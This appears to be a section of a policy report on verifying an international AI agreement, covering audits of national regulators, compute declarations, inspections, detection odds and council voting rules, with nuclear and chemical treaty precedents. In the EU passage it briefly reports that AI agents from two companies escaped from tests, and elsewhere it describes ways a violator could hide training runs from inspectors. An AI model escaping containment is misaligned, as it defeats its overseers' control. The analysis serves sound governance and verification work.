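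An AI list would probably have the least effect on the countries that matter most. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. The United States and China depend much less on anyone's approval to build data centers. After a country left the list, flows also recovered by only 40% to 70%, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. Governments have less reason to reform if the penalty continues afterward.

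### Laws on paper

FATF's own figures are the best evidence of superficial compliance. In its review of 120 evaluations, FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. The results on effectiveness were much worse:

- 97% had low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks, lawyers and other private businesses to prevent money laundering.
- Only 10% had effective systems for supervising those businesses.
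- 52% had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively.

FATF concluded that many countries take a "tick box" approach and don't focus on results. It began grading effectiveness only in 2013, so these figures can't show whether enforcement has improved along with the laws. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that their findings on capital flows are not evidence of less money laundering. They cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues arguing that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance while imposing real costs.

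An AI auditor should therefore spend less time checking whether a law exists and more time checking what happened in particular cases. For the testing duty in the sample agreement, it could choose ten recently released models and ask the regulator for each one's test report, the date of the test, and the fingerprint showing that the company released the model it had tested. It could also ask how often the regulator had sent a developer back to do more work. If this had never happened, either every developer's work was good enough the first time or the regulator wasn't checking it properly.

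The auditor also has to come back often. FATF's current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. ICAO has moved from periodic audits toward continuous monitoring, and can require a state to answer questions between visits. ICAO's approach is a better model for AI, because a regulator's expertise could be out of date within a year.

### An ICAO for AI

Trager and colleagues applied these precedents to AI. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. To qualify, a state would have to have adopted the international standards in law and be able to enforce them.

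In the version they sketch, national regulators would license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centers would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report any training of frontier models. Their example threshold for models is $10^{24}$ operations, a thousandth of the one in the sample agreement, and they expect regulators to keep adjusting it.

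Members would use trade to put pressure on uncertified jurisdictions. They would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from those jurisdictions, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. The proposal includes an option to certify only jurisdictions whose laws impose these restrictions. Normally, states have to agree to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the cost to someone else. If every member's law already contained the penalty, states would have to coordinate to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and that one important market's departure could lead a series of others to leave.

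They support trade conditions with the finding by Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues on trade and finance treaties, but that finding is weak evidence for trade penalties attached to a safety agreement. Aviation is the better argument because the penalty falls directly on the airlines that a weak regulator has failed to supervise. A similar penalty for AI would be much harder to enforce, because customs officers would have to establish that an imported car contains parts designed with an uncertified model.

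Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO leave oversight of the most advanced companies to their home governments, partly because they think international scrutiny would probably spread those companies' techniques. The IAIO would offer to monitor companies for states that can't afford an expert regulator, while those states kept the power to punish the companies. This arrangement would suit the sample agreement's second tier, the states that host large data centers but have no frontier developer.

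The design is weakest when the government itself wants to cheat. An audit relies on the regulator's records and staff, so a government that secretly backed a forbidden training run could still pass, because the regulator would either not know about the run or help hide it. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid audits by moving a project to its defense ministry. The proposal's optional registry of advanced chips would help by giving auditors a source of information other than the regulator.

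Proposals for direct inspection try to avoid this problem. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes several, including one from 2023 in which Altman and two OpenAI colleagues called for an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. Three years later, Altman asked the Security Council for much less. Companies may find audits of regulators easier to accept, since they would deal only with their own government. Two of the IAIO proposal's co-authors worked at Microsoft, and the company's own collection of case studies, *Global Governance* (2024), also describes international agreements as a complement to domestic regulation.

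### The regulators that exist in December 2026

The body can audit national regulators only in countries that have them. The three most important candidate regulators have very different powers, and none was designed for an agreement like the sample agreement.

**The European Union.** Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests, the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain their models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests. The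 exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, however, and the Commission could argue that an agent on another company's computers is operating in those conditions. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as this month.

**The United States.** The federal government has no general AI regulator. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls this a licensing system in practice. The government has shown that it can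 stop a release, but an auditor would have trouble assessing its decisions because it has published no criteria to compare them with. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

**China.** Rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency has strong powers and uses them before launch, which regulators in the EU and US don't routinely do. But much of the assessment concerns whether a model produces politically or socially forbidden content. The rules also don't apply to organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could keep a model in its own data center without triggering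 them.

All three systems concentrate on models that reach customers, while much of the sample agreement concerns earlier stages. None of them appears to require 30 days' notice before a large training run. The EU comes closest, requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a compute threshold. Members would need new laws before either kind of verification could begin, and the American experience with chemical plants suggests that passing them could take years. An AI treaty should therefore ask states to pass the laws before they ratify.

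### When auditing the regulator is enough

Auditing the national regulator is enough when the government wants to catch violators. This is probably usually true in countries that host data centers but have no AI developers of their own, and for many duties that protect a state's own citizens. Auditing may not be enough when the government shares the company's interest in cheating.

| Duty in the sample agreement | Is an audit of the regulator enough? |
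| --- | --- |
| Declare data centers | Only if the state has little reason to hide one |
| Declare large training runs | Not for a state that wants its developers to win a race |
| Test models before release | Usually, because test reports and fingerprints leave a trail |
| Report serious incidents | Usually, if victims in other countries can report them too |

A head start in AI is so valuable that an audit alone wouldn't convince the United States or China. Each would suspect the other's regulator of protecting its national champions, and the auditors couldn't prove otherwise. But an international inspectorate doesn't have to repeat all of a regulator's work. In the earlier example of a training run hidden across 40 sites, national regulators could re-run 188 randomly chosen pieces of work a year, which would give them a 95% chance of catching a company that acts alone. If the international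 body re-ran another 26 itself, it would have the 34% chance of detection needed to deter a violator that had its government's help, even allowing for false alarms.

The body would have to choose those 26 pieces from all the recorded work. If it rechecked only pieces the regulator had already examined, a complicit regulator would have picked accurate records.

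## What inspectors may see and how often they must look

To re-run 26 pieces of recorded work a year, international inspectors need complete records, entry to the data centers, and permission to see what the chips were doing. Weapons treaties provide this kind of access in four ways. Members declare what they have, inspectors make routine visits to check the declarations, instruments monitor sites between visits, and a member that suspects a violation can demand a visit at short notice.

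### Declarations

A declaration is a member's formal report of its sites, activities or stocks. Inspectors use it to decide where to go, and it makes concealment itself a violation. Under the sample agreement, a state that leaves a data center off its list breaks the agreement even if nobody trains a model there.

States report how much uranium and plutonium each facility holds, receives and ships, and nuclear inspectors check these figures against their own measurements. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets out how large a gap matters by defining a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

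Chemical inspectors can rarely work this way, because industry makes too many chemicals in too many plants. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that inspectors rely instead on risk assessments and statistically meaningful spot checks.

AI inspectors would need both methods. They can count chips, as they can plutonium, and few companies make them. But as in chemistry, the same equipment can switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day. The 40 sites in the sample agreement hold 2 million chips in total. Members should declare the number at each site, and the body should compare the total with chip makers' sales. A hidden site with 50,000 chips would leave a gap of about 2.4%. Chips also break, go into storage and change owners, so the gap would stand out only if unexplained losses from these causes were much smaller.

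Many first declarations will probably arrive late. At the end of 1999, more than two years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, almost a third of its members' initial declarations were still missing. UNIDIR mostly blames slow preparation, ignorance of the rules and a lack of technical or legal expertise. OPCW staff visited governments to help, and sometimes collected the declarations during the visit. A missing declaration is therefore weak evidence of cheating, at least in the first years.

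### Routine inspections

A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly chosen visit to a declared site. The IAEA bases the frequency of its visits on how quickly a cheating state could turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. It estimates this time for each material, assuming the state has everything else ready, and then sets a goal for how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing.

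| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unused | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA can relax these goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Even the strictest goal, one month, is a compromise, since a state that starts with metal could finish three weeks sooner.

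For the sample agreement, the equivalent is the length of a training run. A run at the threshold occupies an entire site for 231 days, so visits every three months would find it in progress at least twice. A single visit on a random day of the year would miss it 37% of the time. But a violator that used all 40 sites at full capacity could finish in less than six days. Inspectors could not visit often enough to interrupt such a short run, so companies would have to keep records for years after the work ends.

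New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows how a spot check can test claims about a whole site. The two countries exchanged data on their missiles and bombers twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so they could count the warheads. Because the hosts didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, a false statement about any of them could be caught. In a data center, the operator could likewise state what each group of chips had been used for, and inspectors could then pick one group to examine.

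These inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both sides said they would respect the limits on weapons, but neither could send inspectors to check before the treaty expired in February 2026.

The OPCW puts more effort into higher-risk plants. It gives plants that handle the more dangerous commercial chemicals at least 48 hours' notice of a visit, and lower-risk plants at least 120 hours. In *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, Tucker criticized how the OPCW divided its inspectors' time. By late 2006, members had declared 5,225 plants that made chemicals outside the treaty's lists, and an estimated 10% to 15% of these had equipment flexible enough to make warfare agents or their ingredients. Yet inspectors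 spent only 1,272 working days at such plants in 2005, compared with 15,519 days watching members destroy old weapons, because the treaty required a permanent presence at each destruction site.

### Instruments between visits

A permanent presence gives the strongest assurance at a declared site. Under the START I treaty, American and Russian inspectors lived beside certain missile factories and could check every vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile limited by the treaty. New START later dropped this arrangement, and Wasil and colleagues suggest this was because it was expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more.

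The expense would be a problem for AI too. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, so 40 sites would need 200 people. The OPCW had about 180 inspectors in total when Tucker wrote. He recommended replacing some of the inspectors at destruction sites with cameras and flow meters.

The IAEA uses cameras and seals to watch nuclear material between visits. It treats a broken seal or a tampered camera as a possible anomaly, and inspectors look for an explanation before anyone calls it a violation. An AI body could treat a failed power meter the same way.

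Continuous instruments are particularly important for AI because computing work is easy to move. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from another facility to fill a gap during an inspection. A company could do the reverse and move a forbidden training run out of the site being inspected, by saving its progress, sending it over the network, and restarting it at another site before the inspectors arrived. The operator should therefore have to preserve the records of all its sites as soon as the body announces a visit to one of them.

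### What Iraq hid from its inspectors

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities, including the research center at Tuwaitha, and correctly found that the declared material was in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at sites it had never declared.

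The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to drive the inspectors off.

The old system tested whether declarations were correct but did little to test whether they were complete. The IAEA had the legal right to request special inspections elsewhere but rarely knew where to ask. In 1993 it started a program to fix this, which the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary describes. Some improvements needed no new legal powers, such as wiping surfaces at places inspectors could already visit and testing the samples for traces of nuclear material. Others needed new powers that states had to agree to, and these led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

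A state that accepts the Additional Protocol also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research, production of items such as centrifuge parts, and the other buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. But states can decline the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

An AI agreement should include such powers from the start, because members may refuse them later. Under the sample agreement, members would also report chip imports and other buildings with very large power supplies, and would let inspectors confirm at short notice that a supposed warehouse or aluminum smelter contains no AI chips.

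### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice, requested by a member that suspects a violation, to any site, declared or not. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the timetable:

1. The OPCW names the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors land in the country.
2. Within 12 hours of their landing, the host starts recording vehicles that leave the site.
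3. Within 36 hours of their landing, the host brings them to the edge of the site. The two sides can argue about its exact boundary for up to 72 hours more.
4. Within 108 hours of their landing, the host lets them inside.

A host can therefore keep inspectors out for five days after it learns which site they want to see. Traces of a nerve agent can last longer than that, and inspectors can take air, soil and wastewater samples as soon as they reach the boundary. But a company could delete computer records in minutes. The exit checks would not help much, because they exempt people and their private cars, and a model with a trillion weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. An AI version would need to require the host to preserve its records immediately and admit inspectors within hours.

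No member has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations, but didn't ask for inspections. Tucker gives several reasons for this. The accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources. If inspectors go to the wrong building and find nothing, the accused looks innocent. The accused can also retaliate by demanding to see a sensitive site in the accuser's country. Members may prefer to raise their concerns in private, and the organization's council could block a request it considers abusive. The longer members go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more hostile the first request will look.

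Syria was the hardest test. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American military strikes, after an investigation confirmed a sarin attack near Damascus. The OPCW's council told inspectors to visit any additional site that a member identified as part of the Syrian program, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted or the members settled the matter by consultation. No member used this power, even after reports of new attacks in 2014 and growing doubts about Syria's declaration. UNIDIR thinks members feared the political risks and worried that a failed inspection could damage the procedure. The director-general instead set up two new teams with Syria's consent. The teams entered the country, but their work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could accuse them of bias.

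An international mission destroyed Syria's declared chemical stockpile in about a year. In September 2026, nearly two years after the Assad government fell, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 chemical bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. The OPCW may now have to pause this work because it is missing a quarter of its yearly budget, mostly in unpaid American dues (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

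Tucker suggested using challenge inspections first for minor questions, such as whether a plant should have been declared, and holding more practice runs. An AI agreement could go further and let each member request one short-notice visit a year without stating a reason. States would then get used to such visits before a serious suspicion arose, and a request would be less of an accusation.

### Why states refuse inspectors even when both want a deal

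States also refuse access to protect their security, even when they are not cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side can use what it learns to weaken that state. In many cases, no level of access meets both requirements.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each short period, a secret program succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it doesn't succeed, the monitor detects it with probability $\tau$. The deal saves the two states a total of $S$, which the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. Success is worth $G$ more to the cheater than being caught and punished, the program costs $k$ per period, and the next period counts for a fraction $\delta$ of this one. The reward can prevent cheating if

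$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \delta\lambda G-k .$$

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, either because its program succeeds and everyone sees the new weapon or because the monitor detects the program first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of $S=2$, $G=5$, $k=0.2$ and $\delta=0.9$, deterring a program that has a 20% chance of success per period requires a detection rate of at least 24%. If the chance of success doubles to 40%, the required rate rises to 81%. Better AI training methods would have a similar effect, because a violator could finish a secret run sooner.

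That sets the minimum amount of transparency. Inspections may also reveal weaknesses that would help the monitor in a war or an arms race. The maximum is the point beyond which the monitor would gain more by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

If inspections revealed nothing of value beyond whether a state was complying, Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the earlier restraint-or-race game, by contrast, a cheater with a large enough head start came out ahead even if it was certain to be caught. The results differ mostly because of timing. The periods in Coe and Vaynman's model are short, so the other side can react before the cheater has armed much, while the cheater in the earlier game kept its lead for a whole year.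 Their optimistic result therefore applies to AI only if inspectors can detect a violation early.

#### The evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the programs. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as signs of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

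Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have needed them, partly because factories and pilots could switch from civilian to military work. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

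The third case is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its sensitive factories. In later talks, it proposed inspecting only one missile factory in each country, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. Inspectors could miss some violations under this plan, but both governments considered it good enough.

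#### How far the argument goes

The cases show, often through officials' own words, that officials worried about the trade-off. They show less clearly that the trade-off decided the outcome. The Soviet Union came to see inspections as less dangerous after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, but a leader who wants an agreement may simply see less risk in it. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) itself gives a larger role to political change, such as new leaders or social unrest.

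The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect that a modest number would not change their main results, but say that more would make a deal harder to sustain. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are seriously open to a deal.

### What a data center could give away

The trade-off looks severe for parts of the sample agreement. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an inspector can examine a missile without acquiring it. Training methods are even harder to protect, because an inspector can remember them even if she leaves her notes and equipment behind, and a rival company might pay a great deal for them. A data center may also run military work or hold the private data of thousands of customers, and its floor plan and power connections would help a saboteur.

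Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. AI meets both conditions. Inspectors have to look more closely to tell its military and civilian uses apart, but because AI is so widespread, closer inspection is more dangerous for the host.

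Verification duties differ in how much confidential information they expose. Counting chips reveals little about any model, and satellites can already see the largest data centers. Thirty days' notice of a training run reveals a company's plans, though not its methods. Re-running recorded work is the most sensitive because it requires the code, data and weights.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral third party that reveals only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep out spies. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team. An AI verification body should probably also exclude anyone who recently worked for a competitor of the inspected company or is about to join one, even though this would shrink an already small pool of qualified testers.

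### Managed access

Managed access rules let inspectors answer a set question while the host shields unrelated secrets. In a chemical challenge inspection, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

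The host can also restrict chemical analysis. Tucker describes software that hides an instrument's raw data from the inspector, compares the sample with a library of about 2,000 listed chemicals and their breakdown products, and reports only the matches. This protects a company's recipes, but it would also hide a new nerve agent that isn't in the library, and a careful violator would make one of those. If a challenge inspection concerns a new agent, inspectors can insist on seeing the full data and report any refusal.

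Data center inspections could follow most of these rules. Operators could cover screens and labels, and inspectors could choose at random which racks of chips to count. But the rule about logging off computers would not work, because inspectors need to check the computers themselves. They would instead need a secure on-site computer that both sides had examined beforehand. It would re-run the chosen work, report only whether the result matched the record, and never leave the building.

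| Duty in the sample agreement | Question for inspectors | What the host may hide | Possible form of access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare data centers | How many chips are here? | Customers' names, security systems | Escorted count of randomly chosen racks |
| Declare large training runs | Does the recorded work account for all the computing? | Code, data and weights | Match-or-no-match result from the secure computer |
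| Test models before release | Is the released model the one that testers examined? | Weights and training methods | Comparison of digital fingerprints |
| Report serious incidents | Did the company record an incident and fail to report it? | Customers' data, unrepaired security flaws | Search of the logs for agreed events, with names removed |

The training question covers all the computing because a program that looked only for known patterns of forbidden training would miss a new method, just as the chemical software misses a new nerve agent.

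Some hosts will still refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make a failure to cooperate a violation in its own right. This seems sensible, but the body should report only that the host refused, and not treat the refusal as proof of a secret training run. The United States wrongly took Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors as proof that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction.

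### How many visits are enough

Suppose one of the 40 declared sites is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten different sites a year, chosen at random. If the violation and its traces last, the chances of finding it are as follows.

| | In one year | Over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors visit the violating site | 25% | 58% |
| They visit it and detect the violation, if a visit detects it 60% of the time | 15% | 39% |

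The three-year figures come from multiplying the yearly chances of failure. The probability that inspectors never visit the site in three years is $0.75^3$, or 42%. If a visit detects the violation 60% of the time, the probability that they never find it in three years is $0.85^3$, or 61%.

A yearly detection rate of 15% is just above the 12.5% that deterred cheating in the simplest restraint-or-race game, but far below the 34% needed when false alarms can end the agreement. Inspectors would have to make 23 visits a year to reach 34% through visits alone. Combining methods is probably cheaper. If the body made ten visits and also re-ran 26 pieces of work, and the re-runs had an independent 34% chance of detecting cheating, the combined chance would be about 44%.

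Better detection doesn't remove the problem of false alarms. Suppose inspectors visit all 40 sites, detect a violation 90% of the time and wrongly suspect 5% of innocent sites. These match the IAEA's "high" detection level and its usual ceiling on false alarms in nuclear accounting. With one violator, they can expect 0.9 true alarms and $39 \times 0.05 = 1.95$ false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

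$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+1.95}\approx 32\%.$$

Two out of three suspected sites would be innocent, because innocent sites are much more common than violators. As with mismatched records, a second check would help. If it is independent of the first and has the same error rates, about 89% of the sites that fail both checks will be violators, though the chance of catching the violator falls to 81%. The second check should use a different method, since a faulty meter could easily give the same false reading twice.

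Whether a given detection rate deters cheating depends on the stakes. If $p$ is the chance of detection, $F$ the penalty and $g$ the gain from cheating, a state that cares only about these three things will comply when

$$pF>g .$$

This gives the same 12.5% as before for the simplest game, with a gain of 1 point and a later loss of 8. When a year's head start raises the gain to 9 points, a 15% chance of detection deters cheating only if the penalty is more than 60 points.

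This condition assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even when caught. If inspectors stop the training run before it produces anything useful, the cheater also loses the gain, and the condition becomes $p(F+g)>g$. With a gain of 9 and a penalty of 8, a detection probability of about 53% is then enough to deter cheating, whereas late detection would not deter it even if it were certain. This is a strong argument for frequent checks and continuous instruments. The figures are only a guide, because a government acts on its own guess about $p$, and the IAEA calls its own deterrent effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

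### Sites that nobody declared

All these calculations assume that the violation takes place at one of the 40 declared sites. If it takes place at an undeclared site, no number of visits to the declared sites will detect it. Stricter inspections at declared sites may even push a determined violator toward a hidden one.

To catch a hidden site, someone has to locate it, a member has to request a challenge inspection, and the inspectors have to find the evidence once they arrive. If inspectors find the evidence 60% of the time and members always request an inspection, the body and its members need a 21% yearly chance of locating the site to reach the 12.5% detection rate, and a 57% chance to reach 34%. If members are willing to request an inspection only half the time, reaching 12.5% requires a 42% chance of locating the site, and 34% is out of reach even if they are certain to locate it.

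## What to delegate and who can block an inspection

A member that has located a hidden site may still need other members' permission to have it inspected. In the earlier example of a hidden site, if a council of member states turns down 30% of inspection requests, the yearly chance of locating the site has to rise from 57% to 81% to keep a 34% detection rate. If the council turns down more than about 43%, the detection rate falls below 34% even if the site is certain to be located.

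### Five powers that states can hand over

Delegation means giving a body authority to act or decide for its member states. Founders can delegate some powers and keep others, and the three main weapons bodies divide powers in similar ways.

| Power | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO, once its treaty is in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect data | Staff | Staff | Staff, who pass all of it to members |
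| Order an inspection | Staff, within each state's agreement | Staff for routine visits; any member for a challenge inspection, unless the council stops it | A member asks and the council must approve |
| Find facts | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| Declare a violation | Board of 35 states | Council of 41 states, or all members | Council of 51 states, or all members |
| Impose penalties | Mostly left to states and the UN | All members can suspend a violator's rights | All members can suspend a violator's rights |

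*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation to staff from "pooling", in which states give up their individual vetoes and accept joint decisions. This table mixes the two. The American-Russian START treaties involved almost no delegation or pooling, since a commission of officials from both countries settled disputes by consensus, as Wasil and colleagues describe. A US–China agreement on that model would let each government veto any finding against itself.

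An AI verification body would probably need to delegate more to its staff than the nuclear test ban body does. According to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, every member can see both the raw and the processed monitoring data. Sharing earthquake readings is harmless, and many countries have seismologists who can interpret them. Records of a training run contain trade secrets, so an AI body could not send them to every member. Members would have to accept the staff's account of what the records show.

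### Why states worry about their own inspectors

Principal-agent theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, deals with this kind of dependence. A principal hands over a task and an agent carries it out. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) apply the theory to international organizations in *Delegation under anarchy*. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back, and call the main danger "agency slack", independent action the principal doesn't want.

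Slack takes two forms, shirking and slippage. An agent shirks when it makes too little effort, like an inspector who approves a test report without reading it. Slippage occurs when an agent shifts policy toward its own preferences, as a body founded to check declarations would if it began campaigning for a cap on training because its staff believed in one. That is close to the "drift" toward global governance that Kratsios warned the Security Council about.

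States try to prevent slack by screening, monitoring and punishing their agents. Hawkins and colleagues therefore distinguish discretion, the freedom that states deliberately grant, from autonomy, the freedom that remains once these controls are in place. UN inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for specific results.

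The theory predicts that states delegate less when their preferences differ widely or when voting rules don't match the distribution of power. Both conditions hold for AI. The United States and China disagree about global governance itself, and in a body with one vote per state, the country with three quarters of the leading compute would have the same voting power as Moldova.

But the theory doesn't fit inspectors well, because the principal is a group of states and one of them is the suspect. A state with something to hide will regard honest inspection as slack. Members need a body that answers to them as a group but can ignore any one of them, so a useful test for each control is that no single state can use it alone. A vote of all members to dismiss the director passes this test, but one government's right to reject inspectors or withhold money does not.

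*The Independence of International Organizations* (Haftel and Thompson 2006) lists design features that make an institution independent of states, sets rules for scoring them, and applies the rules to regional economic organizations. These organizations seldom look for things that a government has hidden, so their scores are of little use for judging an AI body. Founders could still score their own drafts by asking who appoints the director, who chooses the inspectors, and how many states it takes to stop a visit. A score based on written rules can mislead, though, as it could have in Iraq, where the inspectors had exceptionally strong powers on paper.

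### Two councils and the burden of finding votes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The test-ban treaty, in the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, instead requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection within 96 hours.

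Neither treaty lets the requesting state or the target vote, and the thresholds stay the same when these states sit on the council. A test-ban inspection needs 30 votes from the 51-member council, so 22 members can block it if neither state sits on the council, 21 if one does, and 20 if both do.

| Who sits on the council? | Members needed to save a chemical inspection | Members needed to block a test-ban inspection |
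| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the requester nor the target | 11 | 22 |
| Only the target | 10 | 21 |
| Both | 9 | 20 |

The bottom row shows the likely case for AI. Suppose the United States asks to inspect a Chinese data center and both sit on the council. Of the other members, 40% favor the inspection, 30% oppose it, and 30% abstain because they trade heavily with both countries. The chemical rule requires 31 votes to stop an inspection, so abstentions help the inspectors. Only about 12 of the 39 eligible members vote to stop this one, and it proceeds. The test-ban rule requires 30 votes to approve an inspection, so abstentions help the suspected country. Only about 20 of the 49 eligible members vote yes, and the inspection is blocked.

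If the United States were the target, its allies could do much to block an inspection. The test-ban treaty reserves ten council seats for North America and Western Europe. If China requested the inspection, the nine other members from that region would need only 11 more states to vote no or abstain to block it.

The 30-vote threshold is a compromise between these two governments. China accepted the text in the final weeks of the 1996 negotiations, after the required number of votes rose from a simple majority to 30. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the five nuclear powers made deals with one another on verification while other states tried to influence the preamble. Negotiators should expect both countries to ask for something at least as protective in an AI treaty.

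There are reasonable arguments for the test-ban rule. If any member can start an inspection, a company's home government could use one to delay a foreign competitor or learn about its work. An inspection that 30 states have approved is also harder for the target to dismiss as a rival's harassment. And the chemical rule, though strong on paper, has never led to a challenge inspection. To discourage abuse, the chemical council can also consider charging the requester for the inspection, and the test-ban council can suspend a state's right to request more.

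#### Other ways to count votes

*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, which Forethought (2026) calls a rough research note, reports that of the 266 organizations in one data set, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Security organizations tend to use unanimity, which makes joining safe but slows decisions, while powerful states like weighted votes.

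Weighting votes by compute would work badly for inspections. Suppose the United States had 75% of the votes, China 15% and everyone else 10%. If only the country being inspected were barred from voting, its rival would decide. China would hold 60% of the remaining votes on an American site, and the United States 88% on a Chinese one. If the rival had requested the inspection and were barred too, the countries with the other 10% would decide, and weighting would no longer protect either power.

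How a rule treats abstentions can matter more than the threshold. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution passed because the board counts only yes and no votes. The test-ban council instead requires yes votes from a set share of all its members. Under that rule, the resolution would have needed 21 yes votes from the board's 35 members and would have failed.

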